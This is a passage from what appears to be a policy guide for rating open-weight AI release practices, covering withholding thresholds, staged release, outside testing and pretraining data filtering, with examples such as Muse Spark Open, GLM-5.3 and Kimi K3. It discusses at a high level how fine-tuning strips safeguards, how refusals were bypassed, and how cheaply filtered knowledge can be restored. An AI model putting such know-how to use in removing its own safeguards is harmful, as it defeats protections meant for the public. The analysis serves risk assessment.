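Adding safeguards after a dangerous test result is a sensible rule for a hosted model, but a downloaded copy keeps only the safeguards trained into it, and fine-tuning can remove those. If a policy's only response to a dangerous result is to add such safeguards, a rater should not count it as a withholding threshold.

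For the same reason, a finding that a hosted model is safe enough to release doesn't apply to releasing its weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant, so publishing the weights would have needed a separate judgement.

### Whether open weights need a lower threshold

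Concordia AI and Z.ai argue in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the capability threshold should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A closed model's safeguards reduce some of the risk. An open model is available to everyone at once, including people who can retrain it, and its developer cannot choose who uses it.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a model's score on a test is the share of attempts at a dangerous task that succeed with its help, and the developer will tolerate a success rate of 10% once all defences are in place. The highest acceptable score is then:

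highest acceptable score = tolerated success rate ÷ share of attempts that get past the defences

If the controls on a closed model stop 80% of attempts, 20% get through, and the threshold is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 50%. If the developer publishes the weights and nothing else stops anyone, the threshold falls to 0.10 ÷ 1 = 10%. The real gap could be wider, because publishing the weights may also increase the number of people who try.

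The main counterargument is that open weights also strengthen defences. Defenders can run the model on their own systems, adapt it and build tools from it without a company's permission. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept this, and suggest that a community looking for threats might allow thresholds to rise over time. In the example, if publication helped defenders stop half of all attempts, the open threshold would double to 20%. It would match the closed threshold only if defenders stopped 80% of attempts, the same share the lost controls stopped.

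Using a model to strengthen defences seems more achievable in hacking than in biology. A defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and fix it, whereas a model can do little to speed up vaccine manufacture. Even in hacking, attackers and defenders get the weights on the same day, and installing fixes takes time. The counterargument is therefore a better reason to raise the threshold for a later model, once there is evidence that defences have improved, than to start with a high one.

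### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to set out when a developer should withhold weights. It takes its "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, then adjusts them for open weights using four considerations:

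- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model, and what oversight exists there. Downloaders might use the same weights in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated personal project.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, including malicious users, careless ones and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes the harm possible. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced downloader could get out of the model through fine-tuning.
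- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount, so the same model might be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next.

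The framework also divides the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting past safeguards. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's own. These tiers are less precise than Zhang's six attributes, but the framework uses them well because it accounts for how they interact. Ordinary users can download a version that a professional team has stripped of its safeguards, so a developer can't set its threshold by assuming that most people lack the skill to modify the model.

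After weighing all this, the developer assigns the model to one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through available feedback channels |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take protective measures | Restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or hosting the model while evaluating a weight release |
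| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The boundary between green and yellow matters most when deciding whether to release weights without restrictions. If a developer says only that its model crossed no red lines, the model could still be in the yellow zone. To justify immediate full release, the developer needs to show that even a maliciously fine-tuned version would be acceptably safe.

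It is less clear how a model could move from yellow to green. The framework recommends reducing the risk repeatedly until it is acceptable, but its evidence suggests more refusal training would achieve little. Removing dangerous material from the training data or waiting for better defences might help. If neither works, the developer should keep the weights private.

The framework recommends "a holistic judgment" and provides no numbers. It does not specify how much lower the threshold should be for open weights, how to measure resilience or how to combine the four considerations. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones while both following the framework. Concordia AI and Z.ai expect this to happen because developers tolerate different levels of risk.

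Resilience is especially hard to judge because published weights reach every country. A developer might reasonably conclude that large banks could withstand a new hacking model but small hospitals elsewhere could not. A threshold based on the best-defended targets would be too high to protect the rest.

Z.ai's part in writing the framework also matters to a rater. Three of the eight listed contributors work there, and the framework uses the delayed publication of GLM-5.3's weights as its example of a careful release without stating which zone the model was in. Most of the framework's arguments rest on outside research, so Z.ai's involvement is no reason to reject them. But helping to write recommendations for developers doesn't show that Z.ai follows them. Z.ai would deserve credit for using the framework if it published a model's zone, and the test results behind that choice, before releasing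 the weights.

### What companies commit to

Meta has published much more specific thresholds in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of which it announced in April 2026. The framework covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. A model is at high risk if deploying it "could substantially contribute" to a catastrophe the framework describes. Meta can then deploy it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The top level, critical, includes cases where the model would make a catastrophe possible and no safeguard could prevent this in the planned form of release.

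Meta's levels apply to both open and closed models, but the tests differ. Meta says that before publishing weights, it will train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do, and test safeguards against people "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". Read strictly, these tests amount to a threshold for withholding weights. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a high-risk model would have great difficulty qualifying for open release. But Meta never states that conclusion, and it promises only that safeguards will withstand "realistic" attacks, which leaves room for a more lenient reading.

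Meta's hacking threshold is unusually concrete. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple capture-the-flag challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta treats it as high-risk until harder tests are complete. The model remains high-risk if, for example, it completes at least one realistic attack on a company network in ten attempts without setting off standard alarms.

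Kimi K3, which anyone can download, finished a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts when the British and American institutes tested it. This suggests that one company might have to withhold a model much like one another company has already published. It doesn't prove that Kimi K3 would be high-risk under Meta's rules, because the institutes' network differed from Meta's.

Meta's example for biology is much less useful for open weights. It requires a model above the moderate level to respond safely to at least 80% of requests on the BioTIER test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting past refusals. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, someone who tried three times would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of getting through at least once. Meta could ban that person from a hosted service but couldn't stop them from using a downloaded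 copy.

The second version also improves the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum had described Meta as assessing what a model added to existing tools, including other frontier models. Meta now considers catastrophes that people could not cause with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". A rival's dangerous release therefore no longer makes Meta's model look harmless by comparison, which helps prevent the repeated small increases in risk that a purely relative standard allows.

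### Muse Spark Open as a test of Meta's rules

In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will follow soon.

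The claim is hard to interpret because of what Meta had found in July. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said in August that it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and Muse Spark Open is probably that model. Its predecessor, version 1.1, was high-risk before safeguards. There are two ways the newer model could have passed:

- It stayed below the high level even after Meta fine-tuned it in dangerous subjects, in which case the release depends little on safeguards.
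- It reached the high level, and Meta decided that its safeguards would hold up well enough after release.

The second would be a much weaker argument, even with the "additional safety post-training" that the announcement mentions. A rater should look for the fine-tuned model's scores in the model card and the full report, and treat the claim as level 1 on the evidence scale if the scores are missing.

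Meta announced its plan to publish the weights and reported two months later that the model had passed. A company that has publicly promised a release will find it embarrassing to withhold the weights, so a rater should prefer a company that finishes its tests before announcing a release. The October announcement also refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" rather than the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. If Meta changed its thresholds along with the name, a rater needs to know when and which version applied.

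Still, this is better than Meta's earlier practice. Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework. In the current framework, Meta promises a report for every frontier release, and an update if a closed model becomes open.

### Other developers

OpenAI rightly tested a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss under its Preparedness Framework, but it kept its exact thresholds private. Özcan and colleagues add that OpenAI cited safety concerns when it delayed its open model in 2025. The delay shows that OpenAI was willing to postpone a release, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a model for crossing a threshold.

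Mistral, like DeepSeek and Alibaba, still had no published safety framework in June 2026. A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral offered only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further capability testing. Anyone who downloads the weights can switch off this moderation, so it can't replace a threshold. A rater should ask Google DeepMind for a result for Gemma itself, not only for its closed flagship model.

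Thresholds that each company sets for itself also can't control what becomes available overall. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4, which the company flagged in 2025 as potentially high-risk for weapons. DeepSeek's open R1 soon scored higher on combined tests of general ability. R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but nobody outside the companies could properly compare the two because Anthropic had not disclosed its tests and thresholds.

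### The American government's advice in 2024

A government could set thresholds for all developers. NTIA considered this in 2024 and found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and plan possible responses, which could include limits on publishing weights. Officials would watch closed models for early warning, since open models were likely to gain the same abilities after a lag. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway".

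NTIA also warned against relying on model size. A presidential order at the time defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. Llama 3 8B fell below that threshold, yet NTIA noted that it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests. Some biological design tools are even smaller than Llama 3 8B.

US policy has since moved towards promoting open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases and left the decision to publish with developers. NTIA's advice is now mainly useful as a description of how a public threshold could work.

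### What makes a threshold scorable

A rater can score a withholding threshold by checking five things:

- **Set before testing.** The developer publishes a dated threshold before it sees the results. If publishing the details would help attackers, it can give them to an outside evaluator in advance.
- **Measurable.** Another team with the same results would reach the same decision. "Unacceptable risk" fails this test unless the developer specifies what counts.
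- **Applied to the modified model.** The developer compares the threshold with the results of adversarial fine-tuning, and leaves a margin for better tools.
- **Named decision-maker.** The policy identifies who can stop the release.
- **Record of use.** The developer publishes what it decided for each model and why.

The table compares the three best-documented examples.

| Requirement | Concordia AI and Z.ai | Meta | OpenAI, for gpt-oss |
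|---|---|---|---|
| Set before testing | General lines exist, but no margin for open weights | Published in April 2026, possibly since replaced | Reportedly yes, but private |
| Measurable | No figures for open weights | Figures for hacking, an example for biology | Not by outsiders |
| Applied to the modified model | Recommended | Promised | Done |
| Named decision-maker | Left to each developer | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Safety Advisory Group made the assessment |
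| Record of use | GLM-5.3's delay, with no zone given | Muse Spark Open released as having passed | Released as below High |

Under Meta's rules, the Chief AI Officer oversees testing and approves deployment. This makes it clear who is accountable, but the officer isn't independent, because they also have an obvious interest in releasing successful models. The policy would deserve more credit if someone outside the AI division could block a release.

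### A developer that has never withheld a model

A developer's threshold may never have stopped a release because all its models were safe enough, or because the threshold has no effect. Suppose two developers have each published three models, with these invented scores on a test of dangerous ability after fine-tuning:

| Release | Developer A's score | A's threshold | Developer B's score | B's threshold |
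|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 50% | 28% | 30% |
| Second | 25% | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| Third | 35% | 50% | 66% | 70% |

Neither developer A nor developer B has withheld a model's weights. A has had no reason to, and a rater shouldn't mark it down for making less dangerous models. B has raised its threshold before every release, each time by just enough to allow the release. It might have good evidence that defences had improved, but without that evidence its threshold deserves almost no credit.

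When the scores are private, a rater can look for smaller signs that a threshold affects decisions. The developer may have postponed a release to run more tests, published a smaller model instead of its best one, or retrained a model after a bad result. These count only if the developer explains how the threshold led to the decision.

Keeping a model closed does not by itself show that a capability threshold works, since companies also do this to make money. Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary in October 2026, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported a month earlier that Meta had not decided whether to release the weights of another model, Muse Spark 1.3. Either case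 could become evidence that Meta's thresholds work only if Meta publishes a test result that crossed one of them and confirms that it withheld the weights for that reason.

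## Staged release and outside testing before the weights are public

A withholding threshold can stop a dangerous release only if the developer discovers the danger before publishing the weights. Staged release gives the developer a chance to discover it by widening access in steps, for example from a few security companies to paying customers, and publishing the weights last or not at all. If something goes wrong, the developer can reverse any earlier step, but it can't reverse publishing the weights.

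### What counts as a staged release

Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with staged release:

- **Delayed upload:** the developer launches the model on its own servers and uploads the weights on a later date, whatever happens in between.
- **Gated download:** only approved people can download the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggest this for some future models in high-stakes fields. The gate works only until one recipient leaks the file.
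- **Permanently hosted model:** the developer never publishes the weights, though it may still restrict who can use the model. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, give the example of Anthropic's Mythos. This version of Claude Fable 5 lacks the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it.

In a staged release, unlike a delayed upload, a bad test result could have stopped the weights from being published. The two can have the same dates, so a rater has to tell them apart by what the developer promised beforehand and what it did afterwards.

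OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019, when it published the weights of its language model GPT-2 over nine months. It released the versions from smallest to largest and looked for problems between releases. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited how capable the public model was but not who could use it. In most of the recent proposals and releases below, people use the full model from the start, but on the developer's servers. This should give better evidence, because a small version may lack the dangerous abilities of a large one. It also means the developer can still withdraw the model.

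### How three developers used the wait

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it promised to start with a select group of partners and then widen access "through a consistent and responsible process". It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Z.ai published the weights on August 28. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's cyber ability, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026).

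The first stage also included customers who were not vetted partners. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use the model on launch day, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* noted at the time, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month. Z.ai could still screen these customers' requests. During the same two weeks, Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash. If Flash had much of the same hacking ability, holding back the larger model achieved little, so a rater should ask whether Z.ai tested Flash as carefully as the larger model.

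It is also unclear what the two weeks changed. Z.ai could reserve the sensitive functions for verified users only until August 28, unless it removed those functions from the published weights. There is no sign that it did. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the same scores on three hacking tests as Z.ai announced at launch, so either the extra work did not change the model's hacking ability or Z.ai did not repeat the tests. Z.ai may have focused on refusals instead, but Fasano and colleagues later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. The model card contains no results from the safety evaluation.

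Even so, the delay was unusual. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI later wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral judge of how well the delay worked.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 looks more like a delayed upload than a staged release. UK AISI and CAISI date its launch to July 16, 2026, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot had already set July 27 as the date for the weights. Moonshot released them on that date, eleven days after launch. Hugging Face's countdown page for the weights, *Kimi-K3*, gave no reason for the wait.

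Moonshot may have waited to release the weights because it needed time to finish the material that accompanied them. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that a detailed technical report and some training software came out with the weights. A shortage of computing power is a less likely explanation. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launch because demand had overwhelmed its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, but it had already chosen the release date for the weights.

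The wait was still useful to outsiders. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 and published their results on July 23, four days before the weights came out. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot still released the weights on schedule, and it had never said what test result would make it delay.

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing but did not use the delay to add a stage of wider access. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI then judged the model by its own framework, without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. OpenAI did change some of its testing in response to outside advice.

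### What each stage could teach

Thinking Machines, the company behind Inkling, has described how a more deliberate process might work. Thinking Machines proposes four kinds of access before a full release, each with its own purpose:

- **Defenders use the hosted model.** They look for weaknesses in their own systems and fix them before attackers get the same help. Software companies already do something similar when a researcher who finds a flaw tells them privately and gives them time to fix it.
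- **Vetted defenders fine-tune it.** They build tools that detect or block attacks. The winning team in a US government contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
- **Vetted safety researchers examine the weights.** They study how the safeguards fail and measure the most the model could do in dangerous subjects, much as engineers crash-test cars.
- **The public uses a monitored version.** The developer learns how people try to misuse the model, and society gets time to prepare.

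The company says these stages should not lead automatically to open weights. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option the evidence supports, and might wait for defences to improve.

There is good evidence that the first kind of access finds flaws. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number doesn't measure how much safer anyone became, because somebody still has to fix each flaw and users have to install the fix. The same caution applies to Z.ai's claim, reported by Axios, that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws. A better measure would be how many of the serious flaws had fixes available by the day the weights were released.

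Monitored public access is the least convincing source of evidence. It should reveal careless misuse and common tricks. But anyone planning a serious attack has a good reason to avoid a monitored service, especially if the developer has announced that the weights will be available in two weeks. A trial period with few signs of misuse is therefore weak evidence of what such people will do after the release.

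The proposal also lacks the rules that would make it binding. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would pause progress or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish these rules later. One of the stages it recommends would also suit its business, because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker. That doesn't make the stage a bad idea, but a company proposing it still has to show what it learned from that stage. Thinking Machines does not describe taking Inkling through all the stages.

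### How deep outside testers can go

Early access varies, but most outside testers can only send prompts to a hosted model. This lets them check whether the model refuses harmful requests and how well it does the tasks it accepts. It's a poor way to find abilities that refusals hide, and the developer's filters may block requests that the model itself would have answered. Private test questions also pass through the developer's servers, which is awkward for testers who want to reuse them.

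Hosted fine-tuning lets testers train the model on their own examples, while the weights stay with the developer, to see whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability. However, the developer may screen the training data, restrict the methods or cut off an account. These controls make hosted fine-tuning safer than publishing the weights, but they also prevent testers from doing everything an attacker could. For a realistic test, the developer would need to lift the controls for the testers.

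Testers need the full weights to use the same methods as someone who downloads the model. These methods include retraining it freely, examining its internal activity, compressing it, combining it with other models and running it without the developer's filters. An audit that used only prompts would have missed much of the knowledge that Che and colleagues recovered by tampering with models.

Outside testers can do less without a model's weights, as happened with Kimi K3. The British and American institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models. AISI said it would put Kimi K3 through its usual tests "once its weights are publicly released", which would be too late for the results to affect the decision to publish.

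Developers reasonably worry about sharing weights early, because a leak would be an uncontrolled release. They can reduce this risk by letting testers work on the developer's computers. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune the model and let outsiders test the modified version, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested gpt-oss. The outsiders then see real results from a modified model, but they have to trust that the developer tried hard to make it dangerous. Letting them choose some of the training would make the results more credible.

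### Independence and the right to publish

Even testers with the full weights add little to public knowledge if the developer controls what they can say. If four groups each independently have a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that at least one misses it is about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). A developer that can choose which reports to release would therefore nearly always have a reassuring one to show.

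Giving testers a right to publish makes that selection harder. The right is most useful before the weights are released, because a later warning can only help defenders prepare. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 before its weights were released. METR published a review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, but under an agreement that let OpenAI check the text first. Thinking Machines does not say how much access its outside testers had to Inkling or whether they could publish independently.

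Independence also depends on who chooses the tests. A government institute that selects its own tests can examine problems the developer would rather leave untested. A company hired to check one list of questions may do that well and still miss the most important problem because it wasn't on the list. Who pays the tester matters too, but payment is no reason to dismiss a result if the tester has described its methods and can publish unfavorable findings. A rater should look for a statement of who paid, who chose the tests, what the testers could do to the model, and whether the developer could block or edit their report.

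### Whether models behind the frontier need stages

Staging delays a useful product, and some people think it is unnecessary for most models. They argue that few releases are much more capable than earlier ones, so there is rarely a sudden increase in danger for staging to reduce. They also argue that a developer should learn little more from a limited release if it has tested its model thoroughly, left a margin for error and watched for misuse.

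This argument is stronger for closed models, because their developers can watch for misuse after release and respond to it. Developers who publish weights can't do either for downloaded copies. The argument also assumes thorough testing before release, and most open-weight developers have not shown that they do this.

Whether a model needs a staged release should depend mainly on how far it exceeds the models people can already download. A developer can misjudge this by comparing its model only with the best closed one. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in building working attacks on known flaws. Mythos 5, the best closed model, scored 78.0%, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 32.2% and 24.4%. Most people couldn't use Mythos 5 at all, so for them GLM-5.3 was a large advance.

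When developers plan a release, they may not know whether an update will be significant enough to need a delay. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training, yet Z.ai writes in the model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". A developer that had planned no delay because it considered the update minor would have had to change its plans at the last moment.

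The objection is right for a model that tests show to be no more dangerous than existing open ones. If Inkling added as little danger as Thinking Machines concluded, several weeks of restricted access would have given defenders almost no advantage. Such a model still needs testing before release, but a rater should not mark its developer down for skipping a staged release.

Long stages also delay access for open-source developers and small security teams, who are the least likely to be chosen as a developer's partners. Z.ai argued that these groups should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. This is a good reason to choose a wide range of partners and avoid unnecessary delays, but a weaker reason to skip staged release, because attackers get the weights on the same day as small teams do.

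The best argument for staging is that it leaves time to act before the weights are made public, which can't be undone. If nobody uses that time to test the modified model, fix flaws or reconsider the decision, a two-week delay only postpones the danger.

### Scoring a staged release

A rater can compare releases by asking how long the wait was, who had access, what could have stopped the release and what changed.

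| Question | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | 14 days from launch to weights | 11 days from launch to weights | Postponed in July 2025, released in August |
| Who had access | Security partners and paying subscribers | Customers and two government institutes | Outside reviewers, one of which tested the fine-tuned model |
| What could have stopped it | Z.ai promised to finish its safety checks first, but gave no criteria | Nothing stated | A threshold that OpenAI kept private |
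| What changed | Nothing documented; hacking scores identical | Nothing documented | OpenAI adopted half of the reviewers' recommendations on testing |

The length of the wait before the weights are public is the easiest thing to verify, because outsiders can check when it began and ended. It should count for little in the rating unless the other questions are also answered.

How long a stage should last depends on its purpose. A developer might repeat its standard hacking tests in a few days. Outside testers may need longer. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 34 days after launch and 20 days after the weights came out. Fixing the flaws that testers find can take longer still. A developer that says a stage is for defenders should therefore base the stage's length on how quickly defenders can install fixes, and report their progress.

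Raters should give the most credit to developers that write down their stopping conditions before the first stage. For example, a developer could commit to keeping the weights private if a fine-tuned version finishes a simulated network attack in more than three of ten attempts. It could also give outside testers the full weights for a month and let them publish their findings a week before the planned release. If the model then finished the attack five times and the developer postponed the release, a rater would have strong evidence that the stages worked. A developer that released the weights because the model finished the attack only once should get the same credit for its process.

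## Claims to have filtered dangerous material from training data

A developer that filters its training data tries to avoid making a dangerous model, whereas thresholds and stages help a developer that already has one. Casper and colleagues explain that filtering is appealing because models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, and that knowledge is hard to remove later. To misuse a well-filtered model, someone who downloads it has to teach it the dangerous subject instead of only undoing its refusals, as they could with an ordinary model.

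Developers also filter data to improve its quality, protect privacy or reduce offensive language. Such filtering is worthwhile, but it doesn't support a claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, give an unusually full account of a filter. The team, mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI, wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons. Their most thorough version had five steps:

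1. **Define the hazard.** They started with 24,453 scientific papers that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making a weapon.
2. **Screen cheaply.** A language model picked out technical terms from those papers, and a simple text search looked for documents containing at least two of them. More than 90% of documents did not, and went straight into the training data.
3. **Classify the rest.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored each flagged document for how likely it was to be dangerous.
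4. **Remove** every document that scored above a chosen threshold.
5. **Replace** the removed text with other text, so that the model still trains on the same amount.

The low-compute screen matters because a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. With it, filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

Lowering the filter's threshold leaves fewer dangerous documents in the training data but removes more harmless biology. The first version of *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that a very low threshold removed about 5% of documents from the final stage of training, while a threshold of 50% removed about 2%. It also reports that the keyword screen caught 98% of the dangerous documents in a test collection, but that more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

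A filter's measured error rates can mislead if the test documents are unlike the real ones. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. The best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines both kinds of mistake. But when the researchers used it to double-check the choices of a classifier that needed less compute on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on a test of weapons knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspected that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer should therefore measure its filter's errors on a sample of its actual training data.

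A filter can also remove part of a document. An article about growing vegetables in water might mention food poisoning once, and discarding the whole article would be wasteful. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to biology. It also made the model easier to control. After training to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, while the token-filtered model distinguished between them.

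Dangerous documents that a filter misses can undo most of its benefit. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested filtering with half of the training data unlabeled, which left the dangerous documents in that half. The filtered model did as well on the subjects they had tried to remove as an unfiltered model would after 85% of its training. They got better results by directing what the model learned about each dangerous subject into a separate module, which a developer could delete before publishing the weights.

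### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter removed everything the keyword screen flagged. The weak filter also did this in the main stage of training, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless. The table combines the share of data each filter removed with scores from the 2025 version. Random guessing would score 25% on either hazard test.

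| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | None | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, final stage | None | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Hazard test, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazard test, options not shown | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The filtered models lost most of the hazardous knowledge that the tests could detect and almost none of their general ability. The researchers left out about a third of the questions in the multiple-choice test because three other models could answer them from the options alone. The filtering would have looked less effective on the standard version, where the strongly filtered model scored 40%.

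The models also resisted adversarial fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related biology text. The researchers report that this is more than ten times what defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened the other defences.

### How much it costs to undo a filter

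The computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not very much, but they think the text would be harder to get than the computing. Their stand-in papers and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect truly dangerous material to take more expertise to assemble.

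How much protection filtering offers depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. This made the models worse at predicting the behaviour of viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins. But most protein sequences are public, and retraining restored the lost performance at a computing cost of about $80, even for the largest model. A filter offers much more protection when the missing material is secret, scattered or hard to recognise.

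Resistance also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. The model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered one, about 3,000 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. But Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions. A model may regain the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it learns the facts. Rathi and Radford also measured text prediction and found that removing whole documents was only 1.5 times as resistant as a leading method of unlearning, while removing tokens was 13 times as resistant. A rater should therefore ignore a claim that a filter withstands a certain number of tokens unless the developer explains what it measured.

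Developers can strengthen a filter during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medical knowledge at regular intervals. The model then needed about twenty times as many tokens to catch up, 2.1 million in total, and lost little general ability. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding deliberately incorrect biology to the training data, but this often improved their filtered models' scores on the hazard tests.

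### Whether filtering works on larger models

Anthropic's experiment suggests that the effect can be modest. Chen and colleagues removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on a hazard test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above random guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

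Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "33%" could imagine a much larger drop. The researchers disclosed only that the model was medium-sized, and they left fine-tuning to future work.

The 2026 studies used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*, but they trained models of several sizes, so it is possible to look for a trend with scale. Rathi and Radford went up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, an unfiltered model could match the medical performance of a token-filtered one with about 7,000 times less computing, and that of a document-filtered one with about 30 times less. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, in tests covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features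 of language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more about specific subjects.

This is encouraging, but the largest open models have hundreds of times more parameters than any of these. It is also less clear that filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. It was harder to undo in larger protein models, but in Glarou and Jaggi's tests the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly with size.

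### Whether a model can recover what it never read

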